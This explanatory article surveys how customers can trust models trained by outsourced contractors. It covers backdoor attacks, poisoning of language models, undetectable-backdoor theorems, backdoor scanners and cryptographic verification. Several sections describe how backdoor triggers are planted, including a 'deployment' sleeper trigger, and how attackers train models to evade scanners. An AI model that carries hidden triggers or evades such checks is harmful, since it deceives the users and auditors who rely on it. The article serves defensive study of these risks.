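# Trusting Outsourced Model Training When the Trainer May Be the Adversary

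## The outsourcing problem and what the customer wants to know

In outsourced model training, one party (the *customer*) has another (the *trainer*) train a machine-learning model for the customer's own use. People do this because training requires expensive hardware and expertise. The trainer delivers a file of numbers, and the customer has to decide whether to rely on it without having seen how it was made. Since at least 2017, researchers in machine learning and cryptography have studied what a dishonest trainer could do without being caught and what evidence an honest one could offer.

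Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, illustrate the problem with a story about a bank. The bank pays a contractor, Snoogle, to train a loan classifier, a program that uses an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount to decide whether to approve a loan. To check the result, the bank runs the classifier on some applications it never shared with Snoogle and counts the mistakes. This test is easy to run and makes it difficult for Snoogle to lie about accuracy. But the test applications are ordinary ones, so the bank learns very little about how the classifier handles rare inputs. A malicious contractor could have built in a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that someone with secret knowledge can trigger. With this backdoor, a tiny change to any application would get it approved. In the story, Snoogle later sells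 that change to applicants.

The bank is imaginary but the trade is real. Zest AI (2026), which supplies lending models to banks and credit unions, counts more than 1,500 active models. US bank regulators acknowledge, in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* of April 2026, that a bank may never receive a vendor's code, data or methodology, and they still regard validating the vendor's model as sound practice. (The guidance is not binding, and it leaves generative AI out of scope.)

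The bank wants to know whether the classifier decides loans well and whether it came from the agreed data and method, with nothing added. Tests on held-out data help somewhat with the first question but hardly at all with the second. Even if the training followed the agreement, the agreed data could itself be poisoned. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for auditing outsourced fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, usually on specialised data). The system does not cover harmful data that the provider openly committed to.

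### What happens in a training run

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it, the *weights*. There may be billions of them. Training starts from random weights, or from those of an existing model. The trainer feeds the network a small *batch* of examples, say 32 past loan applications together with what became of each loan, and computes the *loss*, a number that is large when the network's answers are far from the right ones. Calculus then gives the *gradient*, which tells how fast the loss would rise if one increased each weight slightly. The trainer moves every weight a little in the opposite direction. In symbols, one gradient step is

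$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t; B_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, $B_t$ for the next batch, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the *learning rate*, which sets how far the weights move. If a weight stands at 2, its gradient is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new weight is 1.95. A training run repeats this thousands or millions of times.

Each step is therefore arithmetic, so anyone who has the old weights, the batch and the update rule can work out the new weights. A trainer who reports 1.80 in the example above has made a mistake or is lying. Many schemes for checking a training run use this fact.

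Two things complicate checking a training job by repeating it. The first is deliberate randomness. Programs use random numbers to set the initial weights and shuffle the examples. The generator always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, the *random seed*, so a second party who knows the seed can repeat these choices exactly. The second is *nondeterminism*, small differences caused by hardware and software even when everything else is the same. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) lists noise from hardware and compilers among the reasons two honest trainers can return different weights for the same job. A verifier who allows for such differences has to set a limit on their size, and a dishonest trainer can try to keep its tampering within that limit.

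Trainers also save copies of the weights partway through training, called *checkpoints*. The weights alone are not enough to continue a run exactly, because common update rules also keep running averages of past gradients. Xia and colleagues therefore store those averages in each checkpoint, along with the state of the random generator and the positions in the learning-rate schedule and the dataset. If any of these is missing, the continued run may drift from the original, even though the saved weights look fine.

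The *recipe* is everything other than the data that specifies a run, namely the code, architecture, settings and seed. The *training transcript* is the record of a run, including its data order, recipe and checkpoints.

### Three arrangements

How much the customer can check depends on what the customer brought to the deal.

Suppose first that the bank has its own data and training recipe but not the computers to run them. In Jia and colleagues' set-up, the client provides the training set, training procedure, architecture and settings, and may also choose the initial weights. *OVIG* (2026), a design for auditing outsourced post-training, has the model's owner publish the starting checkpoint, the dataset, the training policy and the details needed for *replay* (running a recorded stretch of training again) before the provider begins. Under these conditions the training run has a correct result,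 apart from variation caused by nondeterminism. The bank could find that result by repeating the whole run, but it outsourced the training to avoid doing that, so the practical question is how much it can check with less computation.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an awkward variant of this arrangement, in which a client supplies data and settings for fine-tuning a proprietary model but gets only answers from the provider's servers, never the weights. The client can't replay any of the training on its own machines, and it now also has to worry about whether the answers really come from the model it paid for. As a fixed starting point, Jin and colleagues assume that the provider publishes a fingerprint of the base model before training starts.

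In the second arrangement, the contractor also supplies expertise and chooses the recipe or some of the data. Mistral AI's *Mistral Forge* is a current example. Customers bring internal documents, codebases and operational records. The system provides Mistral's training methods and ready-made recipes for preparing data, and can generate synthetic training data. The company names ASML, Ericsson and the European Space Agency among its partners. The customer can test the result on its own tasks and, if the contractor discloses the recipe, ask for evidence that the run followed it. But the customer has no recipe of its own to compare with, so if the contractor chose the data or settings with bad intent, a perfect match between recipe and run would show only that the contractor carried out its plan. Goldwasser and colleagues likewise say that proofs of correct computation suit a provider who only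 lends computing power, and they call the case of a provider who supplies expertise "considerably harder to handle".

The last case is ready-made weights, which were trained before the customer appeared and may come without a contract. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on the sharing site Hugging Face in November 2026. Someone who downloads one of these models can test it, examine the weights, and perhaps confirm who published the file. Scanning the file can find malicious code but not a backdoor in the weights, which is a learned behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that a backdoored model behaves normally under almost all conditions.

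Customers can check the history of ready-made weights only if the publisher recorded it at the time, and much of what they can check depends on what else the publisher discloses. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, propose a certificate that the trainer builds up during the run. If the training data and the model are both open, the certificate can support claims about which examples the trainer used and which it left out. If only the weights are open, it can still support the claim that the trainer kept particular test questions out of the training data. They list neither type of claim for models that customers can reach only through a provider's interface.

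### The trainer as attacker

The idea of treating the trainer as the enemy goes back to Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. Outsourcing was already common among researchers. Two days before the 2017 deadline of the field's largest conference, the price of renting a 16-GPU machine from Amazon reached $144 an hour, the maximum possible. Gu and colleagues describe a user who sends a trainer the architecture and the training data and gets weights back. The user accepts the weights $\Theta'$ if the network's accuracy on a private validation set reaches a target $a^*$:

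$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta'}, D_{valid}) \geq a^*$$

The attacker has to pass this test without seeing the validation set. The user also chooses the architecture, so the attacker cannot add a component to detect the secret signal and has to encode the hidden behaviour in the weights. Within these limits, the attacker can do almost anything, including adding training examples, changing the settings or writing the weights by hand.

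A tampered network can pass a customer's acceptance test, which measures accuracy on held-out data. One such network read American street signs with less than one percentage point of lost accuracy on clean images, but mistook stop signs for speed limit signs when a small sticker was present. Tampering can also affect users who download a model and adapt it. After retraining for Swedish signs, the tampered network still lost 25% accuracy on average when the trigger appeared. Good accuracy on held-out data therefore doesn't show that a model is free of tampering. These image classifiers were small by today's standards, but the acceptance test doesn't depend on model size.

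Earlier research on poisoning mostly assumed a weaker attacker, an outsider who can influence part of the training data but can't touch the training algorithm. Gu and colleagues thought this sensible for models that were cheap enough for customers to train themselves, such as spam filters. Outsiders remain a serious threat. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. But a trainer who is on the customer's side can defend against an outsider by filtering the data, keeping logs, and starting again if something looks wrong. When the trainer is the attacker, the attacker controls the filters and logs. Jia and colleagues call the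 two opponents dataset-level and training-level adversaries, and observe that defences which inspect the training data are useless to a customer who can't tell whether the trainer used that data.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists control of training data, model parameters and source code among the attacker capabilities in its taxonomy, and it singles out outsourced training as a setting in which attackers can plant backdoors through the code. Its description of source code includes the random number generator. This matters because, for certain simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a backdoor whose maker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random choices. A customer who checks the data and the code but lets the trainer pick the seed could therefore still receive a backdoored model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest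 that the customer could supply the randomness, the trainer could prove that it sampled properly, or several parties could generate the randomness jointly, in which case one honest participant is enough.

The trainer also controls the last step, delivery. It could train the model flawlessly, record the run accurately, and then send a different file. The bank can learn little from evidence about a run unless something ties that evidence to the weights the bank received.

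A trainer may cheat without wanting to plant a backdoor. Xia and colleagues consider seven kinds of misconduct. These include skipping steps, shrinking the batches and substituting a cheaper base model, which all look like ordinary overcharging. They also include forged records, tampered updates, manipulated randomness, false settings or undeclared data, and rewriting the history afterwards. Banerjee, writing on attacks against the integrity of AI systems, distinguishes three more serious aims: systematic ideological bias, basic backdoors, and "sophisticated secret loyalties".

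A customer who trusts a training company is also trusting everyone there who can alter a training run, and the adversary may be one person inside an honest company. Fortune (2024) reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had confirmed firing someone who allegedly "maliciously interfered" with its model training. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company then sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), while maintaining that official projects were unaffected. These were allegations in a lawsuit, and the alleged motive was a grievance over resources.

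### The cryptographic vocabulary

Even this attacker must have some limits. Liu and Sharma explicitly make the usual assumption that the attacker has limited computing power and can't break standard cryptography.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file, the same length whether the file contains one loan application or a million. Changing a single digit in one application produces a completely different fingerprint. In practice, nobody can find two files with the same hash.

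A *commitment* uses a hash to fix something in advance. On Monday the contractor sends the bank the hash of the training data; on Friday it reveals the data, and the bank hashes the data again and compares. If the contractor swapped anything in between, the hashes disagree. (When the content is easy to guess, as with a bare "approve" or "refuse", someone could hash every possibility and see which one fits. For this reason the committing party mixes in a secret random number, a *salt*.)

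A *Merkle tree* lets the contractor commit to a long list and later prove that a single item belongs to it, without revealing the rest. For four batches, the contractor hashes each one, hashes the first two results together and the last two together, and then hashes those two results into a single *root*. To show that batch 3 belongs to the list, the contractor reveals batch 3, the hash of batch 4 and the combined hash of batches 1 and 2, and the bank recomputes the root. For a million batches, about twenty such hashes are enough.

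The contractor can use a private key to put a *digital signature* on a statement, such as "this is the root of my training data". Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the contractor made the statement, but the statement may still be false.

The same goes for commitments. A contractor can invent a log of falling losses and commit to it, and the hashes will still match. Jin and colleagues therefore separate the integrity of the stored records from the correctness of the computation behind them. Hashes establish only the first, so someone still has to check the computation.

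The *verifier* checks the evidence, and the *prover* offers it. The prover is usually the trainer, and the verifier is the customer or someone acting for it. A scheme has *completeness* if honest evidence passes and *soundness* if false evidence fails with high probability. It needs both, because a verifier could achieve perfect completeness by accepting everything or perfect soundness by rejecting everything. Liu and Sharma prove that an honest run always passes under their scheme, and they bound the probability that a run with a given number of false steps passes.

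The phrase "with high probability" needs a number attached. Suppose that a run has $N$ steps, that $k$ of them are false, and that the verifier recomputes $s$ steps picked at random. The chance of catching at least one false step is

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-k}{s}}{\binom{N}{s}}$$

Xia and colleagues calculate the verifier's chance of catching the trainer when it checks 10 steps of a 200-step run. The chance is 40.85% if ten steps are false, 22.83% if five are, and 5% if only one is. So a trainer who needs to tamper with only one step would escape 95% of the time, unless the verifier checks more steps or has some way of guessing which are false. These odds hold only if the trainer commits to its records before the verifier picks the steps, because a trainer who knew the choice beforehand would run those ten correctly.

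## Why testing and inspecting the delivered weights can fail

Spot checks require the trainer to have kept records of the training run. If the bank could establish that the delivered file contains no backdoor by examining the file alone, it would hardly matter how the contractor had made it. Before 2022, researchers mostly alternated between publishing backdoors that evaded the known detectors and publishing better detectors, and nobody could say where this would end. Goldwasser and colleagues instead defined undetectability in a way that also covers detectors nobody has invented yet.

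### What "undetectable" means

Call the honest training algorithm Train. It takes data and random numbers and returns a classifier $h$, which labels every input $+1$ (approve) or $-1$ (refuse). A backdoor is a pair of algorithms. Backdoor takes the place of Train and returns a classifier $\tilde h$ together with a secret key $k$. Activate takes the key and any input $x$, and returns a slightly different input $x'$ that gets the opposite label:

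$$x' = \mathrm{Activate}(x; k), \qquad \|x - x'\| \le \gamma, \qquad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$$

The number $\gamma$ limits the size of the change. For the bank, this might be a few cents on the requested amount.

Now let $A$ be any test the customer might run, meaning any program that examines a classifier and answers 1 for "suspicious" or 0 for "fine". The backdoor is *undetectable* if every efficient test raises the alarm almost equally often for tampered and honest classifiers:

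$$\left| \Pr[A(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1] \right| \le \varepsilon(n)$$

Here $n$ measures the size of the problem. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The gap $\varepsilon(n)$ must be *negligible*, meaning that for every fixed $k$ it stays below $1/n^k$ once $n$ is large enough. So an efficient test that flags 3% of honest classifiers will also flag almost exactly 3% of tampered ones.

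An undetectable backdoor can't noticeably lower accuracy on held-out data, because measuring accuracy would then reveal it. For the same reason, it can't be exposed by efficiently checking whether small changes to an input flip the answer. Goldwasser and colleagues consider an ideal training algorithm whose classifiers never change their answer when someone alters the input slightly. If that algorithm has an undetectable backdoor, they conclude, some classifiers will look just as robust under every efficient test, even though the holder of the key can flip the answer to any input by altering it slightly.

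The definition has two versions, depending on what the tester can see. Under *black-box* undetectability, the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers. Under *white-box* undetectability, the tester gets the complete classifier, including its weights, and the training data.

### What the 2022 theorems cover

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, as long as *one-way functions* exist, every training procedure for classifiers has a black-box undetectable backdoor, meaning one that customers who can only send queries cannot detect. One-way functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and digital signatures can be built from any of them. Without the backdoor's key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the tampered classifier and the original disagree, even if they hold the weights. Someone who inspects the weights might still notice something odd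 in the network, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the mechanism there.

Hiding the mechanism as well is harder, but researchers have done it for two simple kinds of network. Both have a single hidden layer whose weights the trainer draws at random. In a *random Fourier features* network, the hidden units compute cosines, and the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points in a space of many dimensions, and a typical problem is to find the shortest step between two of its points. Post-quantum cryptography, meant to withstand quantum computers, relies on the same family of problems. The other kind of network uses ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Its proof assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern planted in random data.

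In both white-box cases, the contractor tampers only with the random numbers. Even if the bank received those numbers too, it could recompute every step, find no mistake, and still have a backdoored classifier. The numbers would pass any efficient test of randomness, and the bank can't see how the contractor generated them.

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the cosine version and found no difference between tampered and clean models in a set of statistical tests. This result is consistent with the theorem but can't confirm it, because the theorem covers every efficient test.

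Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor in an ordinary network's random starting weights could survive the gradient steps that follow. Their cosine version also has a flaw for the attacker, because anyone who sees one loan application before and after the secret change can trigger the backdoor on all the others.

### Undetectable even with unlimited computing power

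The 2022 white-box theorems leave a customer two hopes. One is that real networks have more than one hidden layer, and the other is that a slow enough test might succeed where efficient ones fail. In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, took away both for a certain class of deep networks. They measure how far apart tampered and honest models are by the *total variation distance*, which is the largest gap that any test can achieve, however long it runs:

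$$d_{TV} = \max_{A} \left| \Pr[A(\tilde M) = 1] - \Pr[A(M) = 1] \right|$$

$M$ is an honestly trained model and $\tilde M$ a tampered one, and the test sees every weight. The class consists of networks that satisfy three constraints:

- The first layer is a matrix of random Gaussian (bell-curve) numbers. It turns $n$ inputs into a smaller number $m$ of outputs, and training never changes it.
- The remaining layers are *bi-Lipschitz* when taken together. This means that they can stretch or shrink the distance between two points only by limited factors, so that points that are close together stay close and points that are far apart stay apart.
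- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, like the brightness values from 0 to 255 in an image file.

For every efficient training algorithm that produces such networks, Bogdanov and colleagues prove that there is a tampered version with

$$d_{TV} = \tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{m/n}\right)$$

where the tilde stands for logarithmic factors. If a network compresses a million inputs to a hundred outputs, $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.01. Leaving aside the constants and logarithms, no test could then separate tampered from honest models by more than about one percentage point. The bound is nearly tight, since they also exhibit a quick test that achieves a gap of this order. An advantage of one point might become visible to someone who examined ten thousand models from the same trainer. It is useless to a bank that bought one. As in 2022, the tampering affects only the random numbers, in this case those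 of the first layer.

Unlike the earlier backdoors, this one lets its holder take any input and produce a clearly different input for which the network gives almost the same output. In a face-recognition system that treats similar outputs as the same person, this could cause a false match.

Does the key give its holder anything that other people lack? Bogdanov and colleagues introduce *backdoor strength* to measure this:

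$$\text{strength} = \frac{\text{smallest output gap an efficient outsider can find}}{\text{largest output gap the key holder gets}}$$

If outsiders can never find two inputs whose outputs are closer than 0.1, and the key holder always gets within 0.001, the strength is 100. At a strength of one or less, the key is worthless, because outsiders can do just as well without it. The theorem guarantees a strength of at least about

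$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\,\beta}$$

where $\beta$ reflects how much the later layers distort distances. This grows exponentially with the compression $n/m$.

By this standard, the cosine backdoor, one of the 2022 constructions, looks much less threatening. Bogdanov and colleagues report (crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn) that its strength is below one, meaning that an outsider without the key can efficiently find better ways to fool the classifier than the key provides. Goldwasser and colleagues had distinguished their backdoor from naturally occurring weak spots because it needed a far smaller change to the input. The undetectability theorem still holds despite this correction. If the outsider's attack worked on tampered classifiers but failed on honest ones, running it would be an efficient test for tampering, which the theorem rules out. So the attack must work on honest classifiers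 too, and the backdoor adds little to the danger the bank already faced.

### Does it follow that no inspection can rule out a backdoor?

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a backdoor. It is tempting to shorten this to "a customer can never rule out a backdoor by inspection". Written out, the argument for the short version needs four premises:

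1. For some kinds of model, a trainer can produce tampered weights that no feasible inspection can tell from honest ones.
2. The customer's model is of such a kind.
3. The trainer had the control that the tampering requires.
4. The customer has nothing to go on except the delivered model and the training data.

If all four hold, the conclusion follows. Whatever the inspection shows, it would very probably have shown the same for a tampered model. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

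$$\frac{\Pr[\text{tampered} \mid \text{pass}]}{\Pr[\text{honest} \mid \text{pass}]} = \frac{\Pr[\text{tampered}]}{\Pr[\text{honest}]} \times \frac{\Pr[\text{pass} \mid \text{tampered}]}{\Pr[\text{pass} \mid \text{honest}]}$$

If tampering is undetectable, tampered models pass the bank's test almost as often as honest ones. Suppose the bank puts the chance of tampering at 1%, and its test passes 95% of honest models and 94% of tampered ones. A pass lowers that chance only to 0.99%, so it gives the bank almost no evidence that the model is honest.

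The theorems also give the bank no reason to raise its estimate, because they prove that such backdoors exist but don't show how many trainers plant them. Goldwasser and colleagues write that the risk is "real and likely widespread", but "likely widespread" is their judgement, not something they proved. The bank has to base its 1% estimate on other evidence, such as what the contractor could gain and who could have altered the run.

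**The hardness assumptions.** Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist or that lattice problems are hard. Bogdanov and colleagues note that cryptographers examined the lattice assumptions extensively when choosing post-quantum standards, but that assessment predates the advances in cryptanalysis and complexity theory of autumn 2026. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) still treats the theorems as limits on what an auditor can achieve, but it cites them without rechecking the mathematics.

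If the lattice assumptions failed, the proof for the cosine networks would fail too. The distance bound of Bogdanov and colleagues would still hold, because it doesn't depend on any hardness assumption. They assume hardness only to show that outsiders can't match the key holder. Their main theorem assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the lattice problems, while a variant for a first layer with a single output makes the stronger assumption that even much slower (subexponential) algorithms fail.

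The black-box theorem places no limit on the size or design of a classifier, so it applies fully to a customer who reaches a model only through the provider's servers. The theorems cover much less for a customer who holds the weights. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that the 2022 framework needs weights from a known random distribution, which the tampered weights can then imitate. The weights of a pre-trained model follow no distribution that anyone can write down. Their paper extends undetectability to pre-trained image classifiers.

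Today's language models fall outside the class that Bogdanov and colleagues describe, if only because they learn their first layer instead of leaving it at random values. Even an ordinary image classifier falls outside it, because sorting pictures into ten categories requires reducing many numbers to ten somewhere in the later layers, which violates the bi-Lipschitz constraint. The bank's yes-or-no classifier would have the same problem. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore trained their demonstration network to turn small pictures of clothing into lists of numbers. Its first layer compresses 784 inputs to 256, which makes $\sqrt{m/n}$ about 0.57, so the bound guarantees very little at this size. They leave the actual distance for concrete networks to future work.

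One construction from 2024 does cover language models. It relies on *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a technique for scrambling a program so that no one can learn anything from its code beyond what it computes. Choudhary and colleagues call the technique impractical, and Bogdanov and colleagues add that even the honest models in the theorem must contain scrambled circuits, which real language models don't. So for a customer who holds the weights of an ordinary language model, no practical theorem establishes the second premise. Whether inspection works on such models is still an open question that experiments have to settle.

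**The trainer's control.** The white-box results of 2022 and July 2026 require a trainer who picks the random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that attackers with less control have a harder time when the backdoor enters a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. Suppose the attacker labels some examples according to a secret rule $V$ that decides which inputs are triggers, and ordinary training then learns $V$ from them. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and obtain a copy of the rule with the same guarantee of accuracy. If $V$ is so well hidden that nobody can learn it from examples, the attacker's model can't learn it either.

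Kaneko tried this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret rule was simple, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together, but when it was as hard as a cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

This result is of limited help to a customer. The defender in Kaneko's theorem already has labelled examples of triggers, whereas the bank doesn't know whether there is a backdoor. Kaneko says the result concerns reconstructing the rule, which is a different task from detecting that a rule exists. A malicious trainer could also choose the random numbers or edit the weights directly instead of tampering with labels.

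**Other evidence.** The last premise fails once the customer learns something reliable about the training run, for instance by having other providers repeat parts of it. The undetectability theorems concern finished models, so they don't limit what a customer can learn from the training process.

### How scanners for language models perform

Theory hasn't settled whether backdoors in language models can be detected, so the detection rates of actual scanners matter. Microsoft published one of the more successful designs in February 2026. It needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor does. The scanner first gets the model to repeat text memorised in training, because backdoored models are especially prone to repeating the examples that installed the backdoor. It then picks out suspicious phrases and scores them. A phrase scores highly if the model's attention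 stays on it regardless of the rest of the prompt, and if it makes the output nearly the same every time. The scanner doesn't have to find the exact wording of the trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces one fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In a harder trial, where the backdoor made the model write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion weights.

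These are good results. By Bayes' rule, if the bank starts with a 1% chance of tampering and the scanner misses 5 backdoors in 41, a clean scan lowers that chance to about 0.12%, compared with 0.99% after a test the backdoor was designed to survive. But the calculation holds only if the contractor would plant the kind of backdoor that Microsoft planted in its trials. Microsoft warns that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses and may miss other types. The trials also included only thirteen clean models, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of getting through all thirteen without a mistake.

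Khilar's scanner, which is meant for fine-tuned models, examines the suspect model's weights without running it. The auditor needs the original base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it. The scanner subtracts the base weights from the suspect's weights and measures how strongly the difference acts on each *token* (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. These raw scores are nearly useless because all fine-tunes of the same base tend to amplify the same tokens. The token rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. The scanner therefore compares each score with those from the clean fine-tunes and reports the token whose score is most unusual.

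In one trial, the model answered questions about capital cities correctly except when the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:", when it agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. The scanner ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It identified a token from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar planted in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium.

Other methods give the auditor a lead but no confirmation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a public 7-billion-weight model that repeats a hostile sentence when the prompt starts with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked a group of deployment-related phrases highest, but none of them triggered the backdoor.

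It is unclear how far any of this carries over to the largest models. Khilar cites earlier work in which a detector that reads weights fell from an AUC of 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. The AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, found the same tendency in a multi-year programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Reading the weights was fast and worked best on small models with clean ones for comparison, but degraded badly on large, complex ones. Working backwards to find an input that triggers the backdoor did better as models grew, but required much more computation. They consider the problem unsolved for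 large language models. The number of possible texts is enormous, and a trigger could be an abstract idea or the direction of a conversation instead of a phrase.

Their report even calls traditional detection methods obsolete for such models. Microsoft's results, published two weeks after the report's date, suggest that this is too pessimistic for models with at most 14 billion weights and a fixed phrase as the trigger. The results don't address the point about abstract triggers.

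The more serious problem is that all of these success rates come from backdoors whose makers weren't trying to beat the scanner. Khilar then tested attackers who were. When the attacker only avoided changing the layers the scanner reads, the scanner still found the trigger in 12 of 14 models. When the attacker knew the scanner's statistic and trained the model to keep that statistic low, the scanner found the trigger in none of eight models. The backdoor still worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary questions didn't suffer.

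This falls short of undetectability as Goldwasser and colleagues defined it in 2022. In all eight models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the scanner examines, and only the overall ranking missed it. A better statistic might catch the trigger, but a trainer who knew that statistic might train against it too. The 2022 definition was supposed to end this contest between trainers and inspectors, but the contest continues for language models.

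Jia and colleagues found that older detectors also become less reliable when the attacker controls training, and *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) showed one such case, in which a detector's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. Jia and colleagues attribute the weakness to the detectors' reliance on signatures. Each detector assumes something about what a backdoor looks like, and a trainer with full control can usually make that assumption false.

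A customer can also monitor the model's inputs for triggers while it is in use, without changing the model. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares several ways of doing this on language models. With a simple trigger, all of them achieved an AUC above 0.94 once the model had learned the backdoor well. With a more complex trigger that depended on context, two established methods did little better than guessing, while the newly proposed one was nearly perfect. All the established methods performed worse when the attacker had trained the model to disguise its internal reaction to the trigger.

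Finding a working trigger may not prove that the trainer planted it. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop such weaknesses on their own by learning accidental shortcuts in the data. For example, a model that has only seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. Someone can exploit such a "natural trojan" just like a planted one, so the bank would want it removed in either case. But if the bank accused the contractor of sabotage, the contractor could blame the training data, and the weights alone might not show who was right.

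## Guarantees about the result instead of the process

A bank that can't tell tampered weights from honest ones may still be able to use them safely. If it could prove that the model's loan decisions are sound, or correct them until they are, it could ignore how the contractor trained the model. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, point out that a guarantee about the result would also cover a problem that proofs about the training run miss. A contractor can prove that it ran the agreed program and still deliver a poor model, because the data was skewed or training got stuck.

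### Checking that a model is close to the best achievable

Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, imagines a seller who asks $1,000,000 for a model with 80% accuracy on a validation set. The buyer can confirm the 80% by testing, but also needs to know the best accuracy this kind of model can reach. If it is 81%, the seller has done excellent work, but if it is 95%, the buyer should reject the offer. The buyer would normally have to do the training themselves to find out.

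In an *interactive proof*, a verifier exchanges messages with a more powerful prover whom it doesn't trust. Let $L_D(h)$ be the share of cases in the population $D$ that a model $h$ gets wrong, and $L_D(\mathcal{H})$ the smallest error that any model in an agreed class $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve. At the end of the exchange, the verifier either rejects or accepts a model $h$, which should satisfy

$$L_D(h) \le L_D(\mathcal{H}) + \varepsilon$$

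For completeness, the verifier must accept such a model from an honest trainer with probability at least $1-\delta$. For soundness, it must accept a worse model with probability at most $\delta$ from any trainer, even one with unlimited computing power. The exchange is worthwhile only if the verifier needs much less data, or cheaper data, than it would need to train a model itself.

If the bank already knew that some model in the class makes almost no mistakes, it could check the delivered model by counting its errors. About $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples would be enough, however large the class. Usually nobody knows the lowest error the class can achieve, so a model that is wrong 15% of the time could be close to the best in the class or far from it.

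The trainer can sometimes prove with a short certificate that its model is close to the best in the agreed class. Suppose a bank and its trainer agree to consider only rules that approve everyone at or above some credit score. The trainer delivers a cutoff of 550, which is wrong for 15% of past applicants, and reports that 7.5% of applicants scored below 550 and repaid, while 7.5% scored 550 or more and defaulted. Any lower cutoff would still approve all of those defaulters, and any higher one would still refuse all of those repayers. Every cutoff is therefore wrong at least 7.5% of the time, so the delivered one has at most twice the lowest possible error. The bank can check both percentages to within about half a percentage point on 10,000 past loans, without searching for a better cutoff.

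Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues extend this to rules with $d$ separate cutoffs. Learning such a rule takes a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$, while verifying that its error is at most about twice the best takes roughly $\sqrt{d}$. With 10,000 cutoffs, verification needs about a hundredth as many examples as learning, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also treat a broad class that includes decision trees, for the case where all inputs are equally likely. The verifier asks the prover for the correct labels of many inputs, including some whose labels the verifier already knows, so a lying prover risks getting caught. But for another class, they prove that verification needs about as many examples as learning.

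The savings also have a general limit. Shafer cites a 2023 theorem, proved with Saachi Mutreja, that a verifier with only random examples needs on the order of $\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon^2$ of them for any class of models. The *VC dimension* $d$ is the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. For neural networks, it generally grows with the number of weights. If $d$ were a billion and $\varepsilon$ one percentage point, the formula would give about 316 million labelled examples, which few customers have.

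Later work mostly widened the theory. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) gives protocols for more classes of yes-or-no functions, and *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) defines proofs for learning goals other than minimising error. Both are still far from a protocol that a bank could run on a large neural network.

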